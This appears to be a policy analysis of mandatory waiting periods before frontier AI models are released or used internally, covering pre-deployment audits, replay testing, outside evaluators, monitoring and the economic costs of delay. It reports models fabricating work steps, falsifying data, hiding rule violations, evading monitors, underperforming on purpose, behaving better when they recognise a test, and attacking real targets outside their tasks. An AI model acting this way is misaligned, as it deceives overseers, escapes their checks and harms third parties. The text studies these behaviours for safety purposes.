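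Even when a model runs only on the developer's own servers, one serious misuse may be enough to cause a disaster. Google notes that its analysis of small first groups covers service failures but not incidents such as data leaks. A company can end an outage by restoring the old version, but that doesn't undo a leak. Suppose a model enables a disaster in 1 of 10 million sessions. Releasing it to 1% of the invented product's users for thirty days would produce 300,000 sessions and about a 3% chance of the disaster. The rollout would also have only about a 3% chance of revealing the danger, because in this case the fault is discovered only if the disaster happens.

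Near misses could give an earlier warning. If failed attempts at the same kind of misuse are 100 times as common as successful ones, there is a 95% chance that at least one will occur in 300,000 sessions. The developer then has to recognise it as a warning, which is difficult when the attacker has split the work into innocent-looking requests.

The first group may also include attackers. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was about 5 million people. If one person in 10,000 wanted to misuse the model, a random first group of that size would include about 500 of them, and they would have reason to keep any weakness they found secret. Attackers outside the group might also get access. Apple's phased releases, for example, let anyone download the new version manually on the first day.

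Developers chose the first users of their strongest 2026 models instead of drawing them at random. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). The Trump administration had asked for this, and Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

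Vetting reduces the risk of misuse, but the developer learns less from the first group. Thirty thousand sessions with security engineers would teach it little about how a model treats a lonely teenager. Microsoft handles a milder version of this problem by inviting outside customers into its first Azure regions, choosing them to make usage there more varied. Similarly, an AI developer could have vetted organisations test the dangerous abilities while a random sample of ordinary customers uses a version with those abilities restricted.

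A law could use the same approach after a surprising capability jump, capping the number of users for a minimum time instead of barring all use. As with testing during a wait, the law should require a minimum number of sessions as well as days. The cap should be a number of people rather than a percentage, since even 1% of a very large developer's users could include hundreds of attackers.

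## What would catch problems during the wait

A law that caps the number of users or bars all use helps only if somebody finds the model's problems before the restriction ends (premise 4). The best direct evidence on this premise comes from February 2026, when Anthropic kept an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from most of its staff for 24 hours and looked for faults.

### The 24-hour window

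With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could use a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. This time only a small testing group had access, and nobody else could run the model as an agent in the company's coding tools. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel, which Anthropic describes as lightweight. They included:

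- an automated audit, in which another AI model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour
- the same audit with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards or was hiding dangerous abilities
- a replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive encryption keys

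The team found no evidence of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But the team also found that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted wrong proofs. It was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down.

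One day was therefore enough to find several faults, but Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic gave four reasons. The automated auditor had difficulty imitating long work sessions. Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts. A small testing group produces less varied work than a whole company. And with only 24 hours, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint to fix technical problems beforehand.

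With more days, the team could have collected more transcripts and looked for subtler failures. But the auditor would not have got better at imitating long sessions unless somebody used the time to improve it, and a small group would still have produced a narrow range of work.

Anthropic thought the exercise worthwhile and promised to repeat it, with rehearsals and more tests inside the software its staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the "pre-internal-deployment review process", so the check had apparently become routine. It is unclear whether later reviews lasted longer than a day. OpenAI's version for its Astra models adds a period of restricted use after the tests, which addresses some of the problems Anthropic identified. Anthropic still needed to monitor internal use, and this monitoring again caught rare unwanted behaviour in Claude Mythos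 5.1, released in September.

### How rare the behaviours were

Anthropic uses an automated system to review records of internal use after the fact, and has published rough rates for what it found. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview tried to get round a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) and were clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. A 95% chance of seeing a fault with probability p takes about 3/p completions. Because the published rates are upper limits, that means at least about 30,000 completions for the first behaviour and 1.5 million for the second.

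The table converts the numbers into days at an assumed 200 completions per person per day. The two group sizes, 20 testers and 2,000 staff, are invented.

| Behaviour | Completions needed | With 20 testers | With 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a restriction (0.01%) | 30,000 | 7.5 days | 1.8 hours |
| Clear dishonesty (0.0002%) | 1.5 million | 375 days | 3.75 days |

In one day, the 20 testers would have a 33% chance of seeing the first behaviour at least once, and less than a 1% chance of seeing the second, so the disappointing result of the 24-hour window is roughly what we should expect. In 60 days, the same testers would almost certainly see the first behaviour and would have a 38% chance of seeing the second, which is a good argument for a longer wait. But if the whole company used the model for a single day, the chance of seeing the second behaviour would be 55%.

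All of these figures assume that the testers' work resembles the staff's. This matters because some faults that look very rare on average are common in certain situations. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with internet access switched on and its safeguards against misuse switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, 13 runs of the same test before the model's release in June would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem, so choosing the right test mattered much more than having a long time to run it.

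Even with enough transcripts, a developer may not be able to tell what a problem means for deployment. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of them. A sample of six thousand would have been enough to find this behaviour. It was an early sign of the later trouble, but Anthropic, though somewhat concerned, could not tell how it would carry over to real use.

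### Measuring ability again

Repeating an automated test with better elicitation takes hours or days. Finding the most the model can do may take much longer, because the tests have to be hard enough. In hacking tests by outside partners, Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the testers treated those results as a lower bound on its ability.

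METR (2026) had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability from these results and concluded that it would need to develop harder tasks. A waiting period gives testers time to write such tasks, but a developer that expects stronger models could pay for them in advance and avoid the delay.

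Better elicitation reveals what a model can do but very little about what it tends to do, and the trouble with Mythos Preview was mostly in what it tended to do. Elicitation can also fail if the model underperforms on purpose, and running the test for another month would not fix that. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect it.

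### Outside testers

Independent researchers bring tests the developer did not think of, and they have less reason to hope for a good result. They usually have the model for a matter of days. miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking its answers. The table shows some of these figures and more recent ones for Mythos 5.1 from METR (2026) and for Astra from OpenAI.

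| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
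| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Developers often do not disclose these times, so the list may not be typical. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four calendar weeks) of testing is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. If testers had access from the start, Anthropic's 14-day wait would give them half that time, and Dario Amodei's proposed 60-day minimum would give them more than double it.

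Lack of time has limited some of this work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop. It did assess Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the testing period was so short. A compulsory wait would most clearly improve the evidence here, because qualified people already know what they would do with the extra weeks.

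Testers need information from the developer as well as access to the model. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and used its own tests as a supplement. If a rule guaranteed 60 days of access but no such information, METR could be worse off than with ten days of access and Anthropic's cooperation.

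Outside testers can also start before the waiting period begins. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using an early checkpoint, and published them on 9 November. If testers do most of their work on early checkpoints, they can use the waiting period to check whether the final model differs. The risk is that nobody repeats the tests on the final model, and the published findings describe a model no longer in use.

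### Government institutes

A government institute can sometimes find problems that the developer's own tests miss. In OpenAI's test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems. UK AISI built a different simulation, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A team that had tried only the second version might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

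But these institutes have limited capacity and may not get access to the model at all. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests to improve its own security (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, UK AISI, 2026). It could resume most testing only around 1 October. A 30-day wait that began in mid-August would have ended before then, without the tests most relevant to a jump in hacking ability. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute access beforehand, the first time it had left UK AISI out of such testing.

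### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers contributed to the February review within a day, so they can work quickly. Their methods were most useful later, once Anthropic had found incidents to study. In some episodes, an early version of Mythos Preview had broken a rule and then hidden the violation, but its intentions were unclear from its written reasoning. The researchers found internal activity associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. They also found a few training episodes in which the model was working out how a grader would judge it without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

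These methods can help a developer decide whether a strange episode was a harmless mistake or a warning, but they need a transcript of the episode first. They cannot by themselves produce behaviour that occurs once in 500,000 completions. Some are also so new that there are no earlier results for comparison. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was under test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, but Anthropic could not tell whether the rate was rising because it had not applied the method to earlier models.

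### Replaying real work

Replay is meant to test a new model realistically without the danger of actual use. OpenAI takes a coding task that its staff once gave to an older model, keeps the conversation up to the last turn, and has the new model produce that turn instead. Another AI model imitates the tools, so nothing real can break. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and the replay and asked which was real. The judge picked the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

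Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour in 34 of the 54,218 tasks that OpenAI replayed, and Sol in 73. If the flags are independent, the gap is nearly four standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be luck. However, Astra received more flags than Sol in one category, searching for credentials, which is one of the behaviours that had alarmed Anthropic in Mythos Preview.

It is less certain how well the replay predicts behaviour in use. OpenAI designed the comparison to estimate how two models differ, which is easier than predicting how often one of them will misbehave. With only 34 flags, the 95% interval for Astra's rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.09%, even before allowing for mistakes by the monitor or the simulated tools. OpenAI also compared the replay with real use on one related measure, how often models reason in writing about how somebody will grade or monitor them. The two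 rates were almost identical, which is some evidence that the replay is realistic, but this did not test whether it predicts severe incidents.

The method's record is better documented for ordinary chats. According to gentic.news, OpenAI replayed 1.3 million conversations and predicted trends in GPT-5's errors with 92% accuracy, and it committed to its predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing data from real use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) adds that the replay exposed a fault called "calculator hacking" before release. Chats are an easier case than agents because the model usually has fewer chances to affect anything outside the conversation.

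Replay is fast, and Anthropic fitted a week of prompts into its 24-hour window. But that replay did not expose the worst behaviour, and replay is likely to miss such behaviour for three reasons. First, the old tasks are ones people thought an older model could handle, whereas staff give a much more capable model longer and less supervised work. Second, replay replaces only the last turn, so the new model does not face the consequences of its own earlier decisions. Third, the sample is small for the rarest faults. If each task counts as one completion, 54,218 tasks give only a 10% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 0.0002% of completions.

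### Monitored use

Nearly all the incidents Anthropic found by monitoring internal use involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and the company changed the model's training several times in response. Early users at outside partners reported no serious incidents. That pilot was small, so we would expect this difference even if the model behaved identically in both places.

The drawback of limited use is that it reveals faults through real incidents. In one case, an early version shut down other researchers' work along with the job it had been told to stop. In another, it published internal technical material against the user's wishes. A company can tolerate a few incidents like these, but it could not learn about catastrophic behaviour this way. Limited use is therefore a good way to find faults whose first occurrence is survivable, and it needs the protections that OpenAI added for Astra,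 such as isolated systems and people who can stop the work.

Whether a wait catches problems also depends on what the monitors cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a gap in the company's safeguards lasted eleven months, longer than any wait that legislators and companies discussed in 2026. Any of those chats could have revealed the missing filters, but evidently nobody was checking for that. A review should therefore also include the arrangements around the model, such as its filters, which a test of the model's behaviour can easily leave out.

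For a restriction that lasts weeks, a short period of intensive tests followed by monitored use that grows in stages would probably be most informative. A rule like Anna Wang's, which bars all internal use except safety testing, would delay the monitored use. It could still work if the law counted closely monitored work by a limited group of staff as testing, but the law would then need to distinguish carefully between testing and use.

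### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods except monitored use are less reliable if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one UK AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. Some of them are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

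A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought. Anthropic has a narrower measure, in which a judge model looks for internal signs that awareness of a test influenced a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) points out that the judge found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

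In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share r of test runs, and otherwise misbehaves with probability p. Testers then need about 3 / ((1 − r) × p) runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. For a fault with a rate of 0.01%, that is 30,000 runs if the model never recognises a test, about 53,000 if r is 43%, and 750,000 if r is 96%. More time or computing power can make up for partial awareness, but no number of runs is enough if r reaches 100%.

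A model's belief that it is in a test can also make bad behaviour easier to justify, as seems to have happened with Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less trust. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo gave this as another reason not to rely on the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured.

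Spending more time on the same tests therefore helps little. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will both pass, whether the tests last a week or three months. The time is useful if testers use it to make the tests harder to recognise or to measure how much recognition affects the results. OpenAI did a simple check of this kind. When it excluded the replayed tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. Awareness that the models mentioned therefore probably does not explain Astra's advantage, but the check cannot rule out awareness that they did not mention.

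A stronger experiment would give the model two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and compare the results. If a minor fault appears in 1% of runs of the first version and 2% of the second, about 2,300 runs of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes less than a day at 5,000 runs a day. For a serious fault that rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, the same chance requires about 235,000 runs of each version, or 94 days. In a wait of 60 to 90 days, a developer could learn a good deal about whether common, minor faults appear less often when a task looks like a test. For rare, serious faults, it would have to run more tests each day or assume that they follow the same pattern as the minor ones.

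## What waiting costs, and who pays

A developer that spent 94 days on such an experiment would get better evidence, but the delay would burden others as well as the developer. Premise 5 is that the benefits of a wait outweigh its burdens. Who bears those burdens, and how large they are, depends mainly on whether the rule bars release or only research on later models.

| Cost | Who bears it | If the rule bars release | If the rule bars only research on later models |
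|---|---|---|---|
| Work the new model would do better | Customers | Starts immediately | Comes later, when the next models are late |
| Software flaws that stay open longer | Maintainers and users of the software | Large for a model that is good at finding flaws, unless defenders are exempt | Small |
| Lost sales and a shorter lead | The developer and its investors | Starts immediately | Mostly comes later |
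| Idle computing | The developer | Small if other work can use the chips | Small |
| Testing and monitoring | The developer, unless it raises prices | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests |

### Revenue and lead

Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of scale. It rose from $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.956 billion in the third, according to the research firm Sacra, which estimates that by the end of October the company was earning at a rate of $80 billion a year, or about $219 million a day. OpenAI's rate in August was over $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, though Fortune (2026) cautioned that the two companies may calculate the rate differently.

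Delaying a new model by a day costs much less than a day's revenue, because customers keep paying for the older model. Between July and October, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $178 million to $219 million a day. If all of that growth came from new models, pushing it all back by one day would have cost Anthropic about $41 million in sales over the period. The lost profit would have been smaller, and some of the sales would have gone to rivals, which is a loss to Anthropic but not to society. So $20 million a day seems a reasonable order of magnitude for the cost of holding back a leading model, although nobody has measured it.

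Investors do not seem to have minded a short wait on research. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced its 14-day wait, according to Reuters, quoted in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). But the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and the essay announcing the wait also contained other news.

The effect of waiting on the lead over rivals is harder to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If each day of waiting delayed progress by a day and the rival did not wait, one 60-day wait would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. American companies are often closer to one another than that, so if only one of them had to wait, it could lose first place.

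### Defenders, idle chips and testing

Software maintainers lose the most from a wait when attackers will soon have a similar tool. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says it expects advanced hacking ability to spread quickly beyond a few American laboratories. If that happens, a wait that applied to everyone could use up much of the time defenders have to fix their software. Even a selective release can miss important defenders. In April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview while CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, had no access, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

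Waiting leaves little computing capacity idle, at least over a short period. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that assignments to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and overall use fell by only about 2%, though the chips may have moved to less valuable work.

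A slowdown can give customers more computing power. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing power to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Before the change, customers could have had at most 34%.

Testing uses computing power as well as time. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay. Monitoring all of that use would add about $120 a day per researcher at the same prices. OpenAI needs much of this monitoring whether or not a model has to wait, so the wait adds only the cost of the extra testing.

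An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of its new safety monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). OpenAI does not expect to make a profit before 2030, so its investors are paying that cost for now.

Whether customers should bear the burden is a separate question, which Gan (2026) tries to answer with a model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If a company diverts computing power from customers to safety work, they get worse service now, but better AI models still arrive on time. If it diverts the power from capability research instead, current service is unaffected, but customers wait longer for better AI models and for the computing power that becomes available when that research is finished.

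In Gan's main scenario, taking computing for tests from research is cheaper than taking it from customers if customers would get less than 63.5% of the computing after that point. According to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With that mix, research is the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it released. This suggests that such a developer should free up computing to test a surprising model by delaying work on the next one, not by cutting service.

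### How long a wait pays for itself

A simple formula shows how these costs trade off against safety. Suppose a model has a serious fault with probability p. Testers find an existing fault at a rate of λ per day, so the chance that they have still missed it after T days is e^(−λT). They repair whatever they find. A fault that remains at release causes a loss of L, and each day of waiting costs c. The expected total cost of waiting T days is

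pL e^(−λT) + cT

Another day is worthwhile as long as the expected loss it prevents, pλL e^(−λT), is greater than c. The best wait is the point where the two are equal:

T* = (1/λ) ln(pλL / c)

If pλL is below c, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

The table uses invented numbers, with p = 5% and c = $20 million throughout. The last four columns give the expected total cost in billions of dollars.

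| Detection rate λ | Loss L | Best wait | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a day | $20 billion | 18 days | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 a day | $20 billion | 0 days | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 a day | $200 billion | About 160 days | 10.00 | 8.97 | 6.69 | 5.22 |

In the first row, a 14-day wait is nearly as good as the best one, but a 60-day wait is worse than none. The break-even point is about 45 days. In the second row, testers find faults so slowly that no wait is worthwhile. In the third, the possible loss is ten times as large, and even 60 days is far too short.

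A loss of $200 billion is within the range that developers discuss. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The best wait is longest when testers find faults at a moderate rate, because very fast testers need little time and more time barely helps very slow ones. At any detection rate, the best wait is at most pL / (c × 2.718), which is about 18 days for a $20 billion loss. A 60-day wait could be the best choice only if the loss were at least $65 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he found that very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour launching soon.

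If an unexpected score doubles the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 10%, the best wait in the first row rises from 18 days to 32. But a model that is much better than expected may also be much more useful. If each day of waiting also forgoes twice the benefit, the best wait returns to 18 days. A surprising jump justifies a longer wait only if it raises the expected harm by a larger factor than the benefit. That seems likely for a jump in hacking ability, but less likely for one in, say, translation.

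The formula also helps show whether a rule should set a fixed number of days. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing should give a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not impose a fixed delay. In the first row, waiting 18 days is the same as waiting until the chance of an undetected fault has fallen to about 2%. The two rules would be equivalent if everyone knew the detection rate in advance. Nobody does, so Toner's version is better in principle, provided someone trustworthy can tell when the developer has met the standard.

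### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes a constant detection rate, but testers find the common faults first, and the rate falls as only the rare ones remain. The daily cost may change too. It might be low for the first week, while the launch team is still preparing, and high later if a rival is about to release a similar model.

The formula treats the loss as a single sum, but many faults do damage gradually, and the developer can stop it. Suppose a fault costs $10 million a day and customers' complaints reveal it after 10 days, for a total loss of $100 million. At a detection rate of 0.05, the first day of waiting would cost $20 million and prevent an expected loss of $250,000. For faults like this, releasing the model and watching it closely is much better than waiting.

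Irreversible harm causes more serious problems. If a model escapes its developer's control or helps somebody start a pandemic, withdrawing it no longer helps. Three of the formula's assumptions then fail:

- **The loss has a price.** Nobody could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe afterwards, and people may reasonably refuse a small chance of one even if the average outcome looks favourable.
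- **The inputs are known.** Developers can estimate the cost of an outage from earlier outages, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened.
- **The developer will eventually release the model.** If testers have almost no chance of finding the fault, the formula recommends no wait, however large the loss. The sensible response might be never to release the model in that form, or to develop better tests first.

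The third failure matters most for a waiting rule, since a fixed wait ends on schedule either way.

### What repeated waits do to AI progress

So far, each wait has delayed one model, but a wait on research use also delays every later model, because each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock estimated this effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In their results, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

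Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's own estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. These are the middle values of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement in a model. The two sets of results agree well, but both come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

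The delay can exceed a single wait. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each new model takes 120 days of research at today's speed, and each finished model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Under a 60-day wait, researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait.

| Model | Finished without waits | Finished with 60-day waits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 120 | Day 120 | 0 days |
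| 2 | Day 200 | Day 220 | 20 days |
| 3 | Day 253 | Day 293 | 40 days |
| 4 | Day 289 | Day 347 | 58 days |
| 5 | Day 313 | Day 384 | 72 days |
| 6 | Day 328 | Day 416 | 87 days |

The second model is only 20 days late, because research continued at the old speed during the wait. But each later model starts late and then has its own wait. By the sixth model, the delay is 87 days, which is longer than one 60-day wait but much shorter than the 300 days that five waits would add if all research stopped. Häggström assumes that it would take six more generations of Anthropic's models to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a dangerous level of ability, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days if all research stopped, but Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day rule would add less than half of that.

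These results depend on how strongly better models speed up research. In one of Gan's scenarios, requiring researchers to use models from 21 months earlier delays progress by only 12 months. Gan assumes that better models speed up research tenfold over the whole period, and that growing computing power speeds it up regardless of which model researchers use.

Growing computing power also lets a developer make up some of the time lost to a complete pause. In Gan's scenario, this growth doubles the speed of research every year. By his formula, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the final model by about five months, because the company would restart with far more chips. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, which leaves its other research running, will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 or 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

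### Who wants the delay

Some supporters want slower progress, so they would count each day of delay as a benefit, where the formula counts it as a cost. The AI Futures Project has called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, so he regards 60 to 90 days as a good first step but wants a longer wait.

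Amodei's aims are more modest. He thinks calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are a "gold mine of insight", and he thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his own proposal would gain much less time than that, since their figure of 126 days is about a third of a year.

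Waiting can also increase the risk of catastrophe, which supporters can overlook. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of having a model of a given strength in use. Slower progress doesn't change the first danger, but it prolongs the second. If safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, Gan's 21-month rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because the world spends longer with very capable models that are still unsafe. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the effect ranged from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's very pessimistic 75% chance of catastrophe, so the exact sizes matter less than the finding that the rule could either raise or lower the risk.

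### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists' answers to how fast society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous depend on how people learn about the danger. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found in 2024 that society should adopt such a technology gradually if it learns about the risks as time passes. Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that society should generally adopt it faster if people learn about the risks by using it.

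Suppose a technology is worth $10 billion if it is safe and costs $30 billion if it is not, and there is a 20% chance that it is unsafe. Full adoption is irreversible. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 billion on average. Suppose waiting a month reduces the benefit by $1 billion but reveals for certain whether the technology is safe. Society then adopts it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = $7.2 billion on average. Waiting is better, even though adopting now is also worthwhile on average, because it lets society reject the technology if it turns out to be unsafe.

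Now suppose that only use reveals the danger. If nobody uses the technology for a month, society learns nothing about the danger, and adoption is then worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = $1.2 billion. But if 5% of people use it during that month, and this is enough to reveal the danger, the value is about $6.9 billion. This assumes that 5% of the use causes 5% of the harm, which is false if a single user could cause all of it.

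*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. It models a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned or how much the company cares about harm to others. The policy with the best guaranteed outcome is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A fixed waiting period is a crude version of this policy that sets the cap at zero until the wait ends and then removes it. The result supports a cap on users that rises in stages more than it supports a fixed wait.

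Some customers would delay adoption even without a rule. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business that can adopt an AI system now, run a small pilot or wait. If the business expects much better models soon, it may put off a full commitment, especially if today's system would be hard to upgrade. A waiting period does little harm to such a customer but much more to people with an urgent need, such as patients.

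### Lives lost to delay

The best-developed attempt to count the people harmed by waiting comes from the debate over slow drug approval. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a stricter American drug law passed in 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients had lost more from missing treatments than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Critics of the FDA called the delay in new treatments the "drug lag". They argued that regulators are too cautious because everyone hears about patients harmed by a bad drug, but nobody can identify those who died waiting for a good one.

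Tomas Philipson and colleagues tested this in 2008 by studying the 1992 law that introduced fees and drug review deadlines. They estimated that faster approval saved well over 100,000 years of life, and perhaps as many as 310,000. Even when they blamed the law for all the harm from drugs submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, they put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years. So the deadlines may have been worth having even if they caused some bad decisions. This is strong evidence against judging a wait only by the faults it catches.

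Thalidomide is the classic case for waiting. In September 1960, an American company asked the FDA to approve the sedative, which was already sold in Europe. Approval was automatic after 60 days unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. In November 1961, the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. A single 60-day wait would have ended a year before that. The decisive evidence also came from the drug's use in Europe, where it had already done serious harm.

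The largest benefits of AI that waiting could delay are probably future cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, and repeated 60-day waits delayed that by 126 days, about 10 million more people would die. If it could prevent only 1% of deaths, about 200,000 more would die.

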